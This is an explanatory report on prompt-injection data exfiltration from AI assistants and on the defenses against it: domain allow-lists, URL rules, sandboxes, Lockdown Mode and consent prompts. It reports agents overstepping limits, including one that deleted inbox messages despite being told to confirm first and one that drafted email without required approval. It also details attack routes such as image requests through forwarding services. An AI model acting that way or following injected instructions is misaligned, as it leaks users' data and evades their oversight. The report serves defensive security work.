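In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a single email, a flaw they named EchoLeak. The victim did not have to open the email or click anything. Once Copilot retrieved the email while answering a later question, the attacker could obtain whatever else was in the model's context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' own account.

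After the email had passed Microsoft's injection classifier, two deterministic controls remained: a link filter and a content security policy. Copilot's link filter was supposed to remove outside links and images from the answer, but Markdown allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some. A link that got through could carry data to the researchers' server if the user clicked it. An image would have needed no click, but the content security policy blocked it because the researchers' server was not on its list of allowed sources.

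The policy could keep data from leaking only if data sent to a listed Microsoft domain stayed with Microsoft. But some Microsoft services will fetch any web address included in a request. The researchers found one such service in SharePoint and another in Teams. The SharePoint route worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but the Teams route had no such condition. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and a Teams server then sent the data on to the researchers. The policy couldn't block that second request because a content security policy restricts only the browser.

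The list, which Ravia reproduces, was also much longer than the one Rehberger saw for Bing Chat in 2023, with 29 distinct entries instead of four. Eleven are wildcards, which admit every subdomain of a domain. One wildcard covers all SharePoint customer sites, including any that an attacker sets up as a customer.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fully fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before the public advisory. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. One change described in the paper strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. This removes ready-made markup from the attacker's email, but a model can still compose its own link when instructed to in plain text, so Copilot still needs a sound filter on its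 answers and a safe list of domains.

### A listed domain that changed hands

Agentforce is Salesforce's system for building agents that work with customer records. In 2025 the security company Noma showed that an attacker could inject instructions into an Agentforce agent by submitting text through a public enquiry form. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, it put the email addresses of other potential customers into an image URL.

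Agentforce had a content security policy, but it was only secure if Salesforce still owned the domains on it. One of them, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired, which left a gap in the protection without any change to Agentforce's code. The researchers registered the domain, and the policy then allowed browsers to send them the data. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma's view that the theft "would have been impossible" without a way past the policy.

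Salesforce regained the domain, and Willison reports that it also audited and corrected the policy. It then added a broader control that, according to The Hacker News (2025), stops its agents from sending output to any address not on a trusted list. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates Noma's report to 28 July 2025 and the new control to 8 September.

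The new control covers links as well as images, but customers have to do much of the upkeep. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators have to add every outside domain their agents need or risk disruption. An administrator whose agent has just stopped working has a strong incentive to approve a domain quickly. PromptArmor, a security company, advises against wildcards that cover sites where anyone can post content. It also recommends forbidding images from a trusted domain unless the agent has to display them.

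### A listed domain that stores what it receives

Superhuman's assistant could leak dozens of a user's messages through an allowed domain, docs.google.com, which hosts Google's online documents. Google owned the domain throughout, and the domain did not forward the data anywhere. Superhuman's policy was based on the assumption that requesting an image from that domain would only fetch something. Web conventions encourage this assumption because browsers load images with a type of request meant for reading data, not submitting it.

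However, Google Forms uses the same domain and saves data sent in the address of such a request. An attacker could set up a form and collect the stolen messages as responses. Willison traces the leak to the rule that allowed images from docs.google.com but does not describe Superhuman's fix. Removing the domain from the list of allowed image sources would close this route, but users would lose any images that the assistant loaded from there.

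Salesforce's guide to Agentforce Coworker uses the same domain as its example of an address for administrators to trust. This may not be the same mistake, because Salesforce's settings let an administrator trust a domain for links and still block its images. But the guide's instructions don't mention that choice, and a link to a Google form could also carry data out if the user clicked it.

Allowing only a specific folder on a server, instead of the whole domain, reduces the risk less than it seems to. trackr.live points out that browsers stop checking the folder after a redirect, which is a server's instruction to look for the file at a different address. A request that starts in an allowed folder can then end up elsewhere on an allowed domain. The commentary recommends approving a destination according to who owns it and what the service does, and refusing any service that will fetch an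 address supplied by the requester.

Some legitimate images also send data out by design. Charting services such as QuickChart draw a graph from figures in the image's address, so a request for an ordinary sales chart can look much like one that leaks a stolen sales report. A company that adds such a service to its list of allowed image sources also permits it to receive any data the model puts in a chart.

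Companies rarely know in advance which domains their assistant needs. trackr.live suggests first running the policy in report-only mode, in which the browser still loads every image but reports the ones it would have blocked. The trial should last long enough to include occasional tasks, such as a quarterly report. The policy offers no protection until the company switches to blocking, and the reports show only which domains the assistant used, not whether they are safe.

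### CVE-2026-42824 and the promise to block a whole class

On 4 June 2026 Microsoft disclosed another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, listed as CVE-2026-42824 in the public catalogue of known security flaws. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates it critical, with a severity score of 6.5 out of 10. An attack required some action by the user and could expose data but not change it. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and knew of no attacks that used it. The advisory classifies the flaw as command injection, a broad category, and does not explain how data could get out.

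Varonis, the security company that had found the flaw, published that explanation eleven days later in *SearchLeak* (2026). The attack started when a user clicked a link to Copilot's search page. The link contained a prompt, which Copilot carried out as if the user had typed it. Copilot could then search the user's mail, calendar and files, and put what it found into the address of an image.

Microsoft had a safeguard that turned the markup in an answer into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displays an answer piece by piece as it arrives, so it had already requested the image when the safeguard ran. The safeguard's designers had apparently assumed that nothing could leak before the answer was complete. Varonis recommends cleaning the output as it is displayed.

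The content security policy applied to that early request too, and it would have blocked an image on the attacker's server. But the policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address it receives, so an allowed domain again forwarded the data. Varonis advises companies to check their lists of allowed domains for services like this.

On this evidence, CVE-2026-42824 was a variant of EchoLeak. The instruction arrived through a link instead of an email, but the data left the same way, in an image request to a listed Microsoft service that forwarded it. The list Ravia published in 2025 already contained a wildcard for Bing. The domain that forwarded the data, www.bing.com, was also one of the four in the policy Rehberger saw in 2023, though that policy belonged to a different product.

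Other Copilot flaws from 2026 don't fit the pattern so clearly. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces a record from May, which describes unsafe output that reached another component and leaked data without any action by the user. An image could have caused the leak, but so could several other things. Varonis' *Reprompt* and *CoSnitch* (2026) describe two more flaws, which the company found in the consumer version of Copilot. In both, Copilot itself requested a web address that contained the stolen data, so a browser's image policy could not have blocked the request.

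Microsoft's policy of blocking variants therefore failed at least once for images, about a year after EchoLeak. In Microsoft's defence, the content security policy stopped images from loading straight from an attacker's server in both cases, so both teams of researchers had to find a forwarding service before an image could carry anything out. Checking every service behind eleven wildcards is also a large job, especially when other teams run those services and can add features at any time. But EchoLeak had shown what to look for, and Bing's image search accepts outside addresses as part of its normal function. A review of the listed domains for services that fetch outside addresses would probably have found it.

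Part of the difficulty is deciding which images to block. Microsoft's rule blocked images from unlisted domains, but data can leak through any image whose address the model has composed, whatever its domain. Only a rule against loading any such image covers every case. The invented mail assistant would lose very little under this rule, since a summary of unread mail rarely needs pictures from the web. Copilot would lose more, because its users expect to see images from SharePoint and web searches. Even the mail assistant would still need a filter for links, and a separate control if it could fetch web pages through its own server.

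## Controlling which addresses and networks an agent may use

A content security policy restricts only the browser, and many agents fetch web pages without using a browser. When ChatGPT looks something up, OpenAI's servers request the page and the user's browser receives only the finished answer. The security company Radware used this in a demonstration it called ShadowLeak, in which instructions hidden in an email made ChatGPT's research agent request a web address containing data from the user's inbox. SecurityWeek quotes Radware as saying that the leak came "directly from OpenAI's servers". An employer's network filter could not have blocked it either, because the data never passed through the user's computer.

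*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in agents that automatically generate previews of linked pages. In their test system, instructions in a page's title or description could make the agent send out private data.

The program that makes the request can still stop it, because it has the whole address before it sends anything. It needs a rule for telling safe addresses from unsafe ones.

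### Why a list of trusted sites is not enough

OpenAI says that limiting an agent to well-known sites is not enough, partly because many respectable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. If the software checks only the first domain, the agent can end up on an attacker's server, and any private data in the address may go with it.

The other reason is that people use far more of the web than such a list can hold. The user of the mail assistant in the example might ask whether a small supplier is open on Saturday, and the supplier's site would probably not be on the list. Each such request would lead to a refusal or a warning, and OpenAI expects frequent false alarms to train people to click through warnings without thinking.

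OpenAI had already tried a rule about whole addresses instead of sites. After ShadowLeak, it stopped ChatGPT from modifying addresses, so the agent could open them only exactly as it found them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the researcher Zvika Babo got around this. An attacker who supplies the addresses and owns the server can learn something from which ones the agent opens, even if the agent adds nothing to them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Babo reported the flaw in September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

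### OpenAI's rule: only addresses that are already public

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI published a rule that depends on whether the exact address was already public, whatever site it belongs to. It works as follows:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load a page or an image by itself, the software compares the full address with the crawler's record.
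3. If the address matches exactly, the agent loads it without asking.
4. If it does not match, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. The warning displays the address and explains that it may include information from the conversation.

Suppose an injected email tells the assistant to open a page on the attacker's server and include a colleague's salary in the address. The model has only just composed that address, so the crawler is very unlikely to have recorded it, and the software holds the request back. A newspaper article passes the check because its address existed before the conversation began.

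This works only if the crawler is independent of users' chats. If it also collected addresses from them, an address containing a secret could enter the record and pass the check the next time.

The rule also makes redirects much less dangerous. A trusted site can still forward the agent to an attacker's server, but the agent has sent only an address that was already public, so the address contains no private data for the site to pass on.

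OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url. It also covers navigation and bookmarks in Atlas, the company's browser, and searches and navigation in Deep Research, its research agent. In most of the attacks OpenAI knows of, the model's training leads it to refuse. OpenAI treats Safe Url as a backstop for the rare cases in which the model complies.

### What the public-address rule guarantees

OpenAI defines the guarantee narrowly, as "Preventing the agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". This doesn't cover a leak that the user approves after a warning, or data that leaves in some other way, such as in an email the agent sends. OpenAI adds that the rule does not make a page's content trustworthy, and that a page can still contain hostile instructions or try to manipulate the user. The rule would not have prevented the resignation letter in OpenAI's own test.

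Even within these limits, a match does not guarantee that an address contains no private data. The comparison is deterministic, but OpenAI trusts a match only because a public address is "much less likely" to contain such data. OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges that an agent can still leak small amounts of data through its choice among recorded addresses. Rehberger, who discusses the paper on Embrace The Red, considers the rule a significant improvement but not a complete solution.

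He also doubts that every team at OpenAI will apply it. A developer who has never heard of it could leave it out of the next product, much as the iPhone app lacked the earlier check.

The rule can also block harmless pages. Many links in a mailbox are made for one recipient, such as those to a parcel-tracking page or a shared document. The crawler has probably never seen them, so the agent cannot open them without a warning. A mail assistant would therefore probably produce more false alarms, which OpenAI wanted to avoid, than an assistant that mostly reads the news.

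According to Embrace The Red, addresses that the user types are an exception and count as safe for the rest of the chat. This is sensible because the user chose the destination, but it depends on the software keeping the user's words separate from text from other sources.

### Anthropic's rule: where the address came from

Anthropic's web_fetch tool, which retrieves web pages, restricts addresses according to where they came from. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Web fetch tool*, Claude may not construct addresses itself. It can fetch an address only if the address has already appeared in a user's message, in the output of a tool that the developer runs, or in the results of an earlier search or fetch. The tool also rejects any address longer than 250 characters.

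This rule needs no record of the public web, and it lets Claude open a private link that the user pastes. But it accepts an address because someone other than the model wrote it, and that person may be the attacker.

Willison noticed this problem when the tool appeared in September 2025. Many applications paste outside text into the part of the input meant for the user's message, so an address from a stranger can pass as one from the user. He still thought the ban on constructed addresses gave the most protection, because common attacks need the model to write the stolen data into an address.

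In July 2026, Willison (2026) described a gap that Ayush Paul had found in the version of the tool in Claude's chat app. The tool also accepted links inside pages it had already fetched, which would be safe only if a page's author could learn nothing from which links Claude followed. Paul set up a site that led Claude through a series of links and extracted the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had remembered from earlier conversations. A similar assumption had failed at OpenAI the year before.

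Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links on pages it has fetched. It did not pay Paul a bounty, saying its own staff had already identified the problem. The stricter rule makes Claude less useful for research, because Claude cannot go from a report's contents page to a chapter unless a search returns the chapter's address or the user supplies it.

Developers who build their own products on Claude don't get the stricter rule automatically. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of the guide as it stood in November 2026, still lists earlier fetch results among the sources the tool accepts by default. The table compares the three versions for an address with only one origin. "If public" means ChatGPT loads the address if the crawler has recorded it, and otherwise refuses or warns.

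| Origin of the address | ChatGPT | Claude chat app since July 2026 | Anthropic's developer tool by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | Loads | Loads | Loads |
| A web search returned it | If public | Loads | Loads |
| A fetched page contained it | If public | Refuses | Loads |
| The model composed it | If public | Refuses | Refuses |

A newer setting, url_sources, lets developers turn off any of the permitted sources or limit it to particular tools. They can use it to exclude links found in fetched pages, as the chat app does.

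The setting also deals with a weakness in the last row of the table. Some tools repeat text that Claude has written, for instance in an error message. The software then wrongly treats any address in that text as coming from the tool, so the ban on constructed addresses no longer works. Anthropic's guide explains how to exclude such tools. web_fetch also refuses an address that appears to contain a password or an access key, unless the developer or the user supplied that credential.

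The default settings would be a poor choice for the hypothetical mail assistant. If it reads the mailbox through a tool that the developer runs, every link in the stranger's email counts as part of a tool result, and web_fetch will open it. Turning off tool results as a source of links blocks the stranger's links, but a user who wants the assistant to open a colleague's link then has to paste it into the chat.

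Anthropic advises against using web_fetch where Claude handles untrusted text alongside sensitive data. It suggests that developers worried about leaks turn the tool off, cap the number of fetches, or restrict it to a list of domains. Willison considers the list much stronger than the provenance rule, provided that none of the domains can be used to send data out, which he admits is hard to ensure. An older edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that a domain name can contain a letter from another alphabet that looks identical to the expected one, so a developer who checks the list by eye could miss it.

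### Network allow-lists for agents that run code

An agent that can run code can write a program that opens its own internet connection, where the rules inside a fetching tool don't apply. Developers therefore run the code in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. Traffic from the sandbox goes through a proxy, an intermediary program that blocks any destination not on an allow-list. If the sandbox has no other connection, any code that an injected instruction makes the model write can reach only the listed destinations.

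In OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, a developer can turn on internet access, list permitted domains and restrict the HTTP methods, the types of request that a program may send. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) includes a picture of these settings. A developer could allow requests that read data and refuse those that submit it. This would block many uploads but not every leak, since Superhuman's assistant leaked mail through a type of request meant for reading.

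The list of allowed domains can rarely be empty, because programmers need to download packages and documentation. But a single bad entry can let an attacker extract data. Google's programming tool Antigravity restricted its browser to a default list of domains, but Willison noted in November 2025 that the list included a public service for recording incoming web requests. An attacker could use that service to read whatever the agent sent there.

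The software that enforces the list can also be faulty. SecurityWeek describes two flaws in the network sandbox of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One made the sandbox treat an instruction to block all outgoing traffic as permission to allow everything, so a user who chose the strictest setting could have had no protection without knowing it. Anthropic fixed it in November 2025. The other was in how the proxy handled destination names, and could have let traffic through to unapproved destinations. Anthropic fixed that too, but Aonan Guan, the researcher who found it, complained that the company did so silently.

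### The Claude Cowork case

In January 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. It ran code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) that could connect to only a short list of domains.

Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an attacker could steal files through one of them. In the demonstration, the user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a file containing a hidden injection. Claude sent the attacker's Anthropic account a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork did not ask the user for approval at any point.

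The permitted domain was Anthropic's own, which programs use to reach the company's services. Anthropic's other customers can also store files through that domain, and the attacker was one of them. The software checked only the domain and not the receiving account, so it allowed an upload to the attacker's account. The domain must have looked like the safest entry on the list, since Anthropic already processes whatever a user gives to Claude.

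Rehberger had reported the gap to Anthropic before Cowork existed, after finding it in the environment where Claude runs code. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that the default setting there was "Package managers only", yet the first domain on its list was Anthropic's. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged the report but did not fix the flaw, which carried over to Cowork. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but a similar theft worked with Opus 4.5, which is known for better resistance to injections.

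InfoQ (2026) describes the eventual fix, a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only that machine's own session token (a temporary credential). An upload to somebody else's account therefore fails, even though the domain is still on the list. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, which should prevent the kind of forwarding that defeated Microsoft's image policy.

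InfoQ concludes that allowing a domain grants access to every function reachable through it. Anthropic could narrow that access because it runs both the virtual machine and the service, so it can tie one to the other. A company that allows another firm's service often cannot do this. For example, Claude's default setting allows GitHub, and a check of the domain alone cannot distinguish the user's GitHub account from a stranger's.

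The restrictions on the virtual machine also have a limit, because they apply only to what runs inside it. Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer to make it more reliable, but the code the agent writes still runs inside. Tools that run elsewhere need their own rules. For example, web_fetch runs on Anthropic's servers, so a list enforced in the virtual machine cannot restrict it.

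### Lockdown Mode

A company can turn off most of the agent's connections instead of deciding which destinations are safe. OpenAI introduced this option, called Lockdown Mode, for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts on 4 June. A user or an administrator has to turn it on.

According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the company's help page, the mode has these effects on ChatGPT:

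- Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web, though users can still upload and generate images.
- Deep Research and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out longer tasks by itself, are unavailable.
- Users cannot give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for documents and programs.
- ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, but it can still work on files that the user uploads.

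Stored pages block an exfiltration route that the address rules only partly block. Under the public-address rule, the agent still contacts the website, so the site's owner can see which pages it requests. In Lockdown Mode, the agent reads OpenAI's stored copy, and browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. An attacker's server therefore receives nothing when the agent opens a page or follows its links, even if the attacker wrote both. The attacks by Babo and Paul both depended on requests that reached the attacker's server.

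The drawback is that a stored page may be out of date, and some pages will be missing. The agent might find the supplier's usual opening hours, but not a notice posted this morning that the shop is closed. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also turns off ChatGPT's financial and shopping features and restricts live connections to outside services, which could include the user's mailbox. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls the trade-off "significant".

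In larger organisations, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off all connected apps, and administrators decide which ones remain available. OpenAI advises them to consider who can see the result of each action. It warns against letting an agent write anything where an attacker might be able to read it, even in a trusted app. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to carry data out, but it can supply the data an attacker wants to steal. If an administrator lets the invented assistant both read and send mail, an injection could make it send the mailbox's contents to an attacker despite Lockdown Mode.

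This is one reason OpenAI does not promise that the mode will prevent every leak. The apps that remain on can still send data, even though the disabled features cannot. OpenAI also mentions undiscovered techniques and unforeseen combinations of features. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex. It also doesn't keep injections out, so hostile text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

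Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because it removes ways of sending data out and does not rely on another model to judge what is safe. But he concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not provide "robust protection against sufficiently determined data exfiltration attacks". In its February announcement, OpenAI described the mode as "not necessary for most users" and gave executives and security teams at prominent organisations as examples of those who might need it. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, said in June that it was "not meant for everyone" but worthwhile for people at higher risk.

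These positions are compatible, because Willison describes what a determined attacker could do, while OpenAI judges how likely most people are to meet one. Neither gives a figure for how often data leaks under the default settings. OpenAI's advice is reasonable if attackers concentrate on prominent people, as they probably do when an attack takes a lot of work. It is less convincing for an injection that an attacker can send to thousands of mailboxes with almost no effort, since the attacker does not need to know in advance whose mail is valuable.

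Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. Someone might leave it on for work with confidential files and turn it off to plan a holiday. But the holiday chat might still contain private information, because ChatGPT can remember details from earlier conversations and Lockdown Mode does not change its memory settings. Paul's attack on Claude obtained this kind of information.

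## What a consent prompt must do to stop an injected action

An assistant that writes to customers has to send mail outside the company, so blocking all external mail would make it useless. A list of approved recipients works only if the user writes to a small, stable group of people. In other cases, the software can hold the message until the user consents to sending it.

### Four forms of consent

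Software can obtain the user's consent in four ways:

- The user performs the last step. Copilot in Outlook drafts a message, and the user sends it.
- The user approves each action. The agent prepares a complete request, such as an email with its recipients and attachments, and the software carries it out when the user clicks a button.
- The software asks only about exceptions. ChatGPT opens web addresses that are already public without asking, and may show a warning about others.
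- The user sets standing rules in advance. A user might always allow the agent to read the calendar, never allow it to delete mail, and have it ask before it sends anything.

Leaving the last step to the user gives the most protection, because the agent doesn't need a tool for sending. In OpenAI's test, the resignation letter would have stayed in the drafts folder until the user opened and sent it. The mail program, which the model does not control, displays the recipients and the text that will go out. However, the user has to be present for every message, which rules out an agent that works overnight. The user's decision also comes too late if displaying the draft has already leaked data through an image.

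Most products combine several forms. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was running, 16 let users set standing limits on the folders, services or networks the agent could use, and 14 let users write policies about its behavior.

### A guaranteed pause without a guaranteed answer

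Even if a system always pauses for consent before an action, the user's decision is not deterministic. The same person might refuse a request one day and approve an identical one another day, and an attacker can make approval more likely by making a harmful request look routine.

Even the pause is deterministic only if ordinary software enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the model's input. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to the plain-language policy files that many programming agents read, because compliance depends on the model, which an injection may have taken over.

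The argument that consent limits the damage from an injection has five premises:

1. The prompt appears before every harmful action.
2. It shows what will really happen.
3. It contains what the user needs to judge the action.
4. The user reads it and decides with care.
5. The software then does exactly what the user approved.

If any of these premises fails, a harmful action can go ahead, sometimes with the user's apparent approval. Whether people read prompts depends largely on habit and fatigue, while the other premises depend mainly on how developers build the software.

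### Prompts that don't appear

Wang and colleagues concluded from public documentation that no production system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. The products do not always behave that way in use. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), two acted without asking where a user would have expected a prompt.

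Claude's chat app offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July. They reported it to Anthropic on 2 July and mention no fix. When they asked Claude why it hadn't asked, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence, but the log entry doesn't depend on it.

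The researchers had asked for an email, and an unsent draft does little harm, so many users would have been glad to skip the prompt. The problem is assuming that "Needs approval" always produces one. Michael and Roesner infer that a model sometimes reviews actions under this setting without telling the user. If so, the prompt is not guaranteed to appear, and an injection could suppress it by convincing the reviewing model that the user has already agreed.

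ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings. It opened a Gmail account through the browser without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed permission to reach the same account. A permission attached to one tool therefore does not protect data that the agent can reach with another.

Software that asks only about harmful actions also has to recognise them. Yan built a program in which a language model sorted tools into categories, such as those that send, spend or delete, so that users could set rules for each category. When Yan simulated a rule that blocked one category at a time, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. An agent can also get around a rule based on amounts by splitting one large action into pieces too small to require approval, as Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What,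 Exactly?*.

### What the prompt displays and what the software runs

European rules for remote payments require a bank to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to issue a confirmation code that works only for that amount and payee. Kodathala and colleagues propose a similar standard for agents. A compromised agent must not be able to produce the approval itself, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs.

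Many prompts fall short because the agent writes the description the user reads. Suppose the user of the invented mailbox asks the agent to send a report to a manager, and an injection makes it add a stranger as a hidden recipient. An agent that writes its own prompt can describe the rest of the email accurately but leave out the stranger. The stranger's address would appear on the screen if ordinary software built the prompt from the request it is about to run.

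Kodathala and colleagues tested such a case with 15 language models in place of the user. All 15 approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the one the software built. Across a wider set of attacks, the software's description raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the results show that the better prompt contained the necessary information, but not that a busy person would notice it.

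An accurate prompt still fails if the software then runs something other than what the user approved. This can happen when an approval applies to a tool or a session instead of one exact request. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that carry out an agent's steps. In eight of them, they could measure whether a request could change after approval. In four of those eight it could, so reading every word of the prompt would not have protected the user.

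The remedy is to store the request and compute a digest of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. The user's approval applies to that digest, and the software runs only the stored copy. In Kodathala and colleagues' version, the user approves on a phone, which signs the digest. This version blocked the substitutions that had succeeded every time under looser approval. The phone made no measurable difference compared with a prompt from trusted software on the agent's own computer, though it would matter if an attacker controlled that computer.

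Developers can therefore use deterministic code both to display the proposed action and to link that display to the action executed. But even an accurate prompt can omit the fact that makes an action harmful.

### A permitted file sent to a permitted recipient

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the company's outside auditor "summary totals only". An injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

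The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The prompt can show all of this accurately, and the software can send that exact file to the auditor. The email still breaks the user's restriction, because the auditor was entitled to the totals but not the rows. A list of approved recipients would not have stopped it either.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because the reviewer can see it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. Adding the full history to the prompt would supply the missing fact, but the user would have to find the relevant steps among perhaps a dozen and connect them.

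Their design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, does this work for the user. It has four principles:

- The prompt repeats the user's original restriction word for word.
- It shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a trusted record of events and not from the agent's description. If any of these changes after the review, the software checks the action again.
- It states the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps in one place. In the example, it explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
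- The user can open the events behind each statement, and the prompt marks missing evidence as missing.

The user still has to compare the raw rows with the words "summary totals only" and decide whether the email is a violation, because the consent prompt doesn't label it as one.

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three simpler prompts. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each design, made 12 decisions each, 960 in total. Half of the requests were unsafe. The conventional prompt briefly described the action, and the second design added the action's exact details. The third, a log, also included the user's restriction and every earlier event in chronological order. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the action's consequence.

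| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conventional | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Comparing the log with the ledger isolates the effect of how those facts are arranged. After statistical adjustment, people using the ledger approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than people using the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more, which includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that the arrangement helped. With each design, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

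Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, whereas the user of a real mailbox might approve hundreds of harmless requests before meeting a bad one. Hossain and colleagues expect the habit of approving requests to become the main danger when unsafe ones are that rare.

Software can also use the same record of events to block actions without asking anyone. In a separate test with two small models, unsafe actions went ahead in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks without blocking, and in 6 and 7 when the software blocked every action it judged forbidden or unclear. With blocking, each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. These results depend on the software tracking data from file to file and recording every step. When parts of the record were missing, blocking every unclear case reduced the share of harmless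 tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the software could instead refer unclear cases to the user and explain what evidence is missing.

### The gap between research designs and products

A decision with the ledger took about twice as long as one with a conventional prompt. At twenty prompts a day, the decisions would take eleven minutes instead of five and a half. A design that shows people more therefore needs to ask them less often. Besides trying out the five products, Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, many of which try to reduce the user's effort.

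They compare these systems at three stages. First, the user specifies a policy, perhaps by describing it in plain language, choosing from a menu or writing formal rules. The software then derives an internal policy from it. Finally, ordinary code, another model or the user enforces that internal policy while the agent works.

In the invented mailbox, the user might write "don't send contracts to outsiders". A model could turn this into a rule that blocks any attachment labelled as a contract unless the recipient has a company address, and the mail program could check every message against the rule. That check is deterministic, but if the model has misunderstood the sentence, the program will enforce the wrong rule every time.

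Michael and Roesner find three recurring aims across the 21 proposed systems: little effort for the user, a formally defined policy, and deterministic enforcement. No system fully achieves all three. Twelve reduce the user's effort. Of those, five also emphasise deterministic enforcement and two define their policies formally, but none does both. None of the 21 has a formal proof that its enforcement code works correctly.

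AC4A (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) is one of the two systems that come closest. A user can ask in plain language for the agent to have access to the calendar for July. A model turns this into a formal permission, which the user can review and correct before it takes effect. Permissions can overlap, and removing one doesn't end access that another still covers, so the user has to keep track of the overlaps. Michael and Roesner do not count its enforcement as deterministic, because it relies on functions supplied by each tool's makers, and those functions could use a model.

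PRUDENTIA, from Microsoft researchers, enforces fixed rules and asks the user when an action does not satisfy them. Michael and Roesner judge that it still demands a lot of the user. They classify a user's decision at a prompt as deterministic enforcement, a label that fits the pause for approval better than the user's answer, which is less predictable.

The commercial agents tended towards two extremes. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant approval in advance. This gives the user control but also many prompts. At the other extreme, a model decides what to approve, and the user sees little of how it decides. This was clearer to users in OpenAI's Codex than in Claude's chat app, because Codex's automated review was a visible setting that was off by default, but once turned on, it applied to every tool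 in the session.

Most of the products let users edit permissions later, while only six of the 21 research systems clearly did. Claude Cowork was an exception among the products. Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw its access to a folder once the user had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but reopened sessions kept it.

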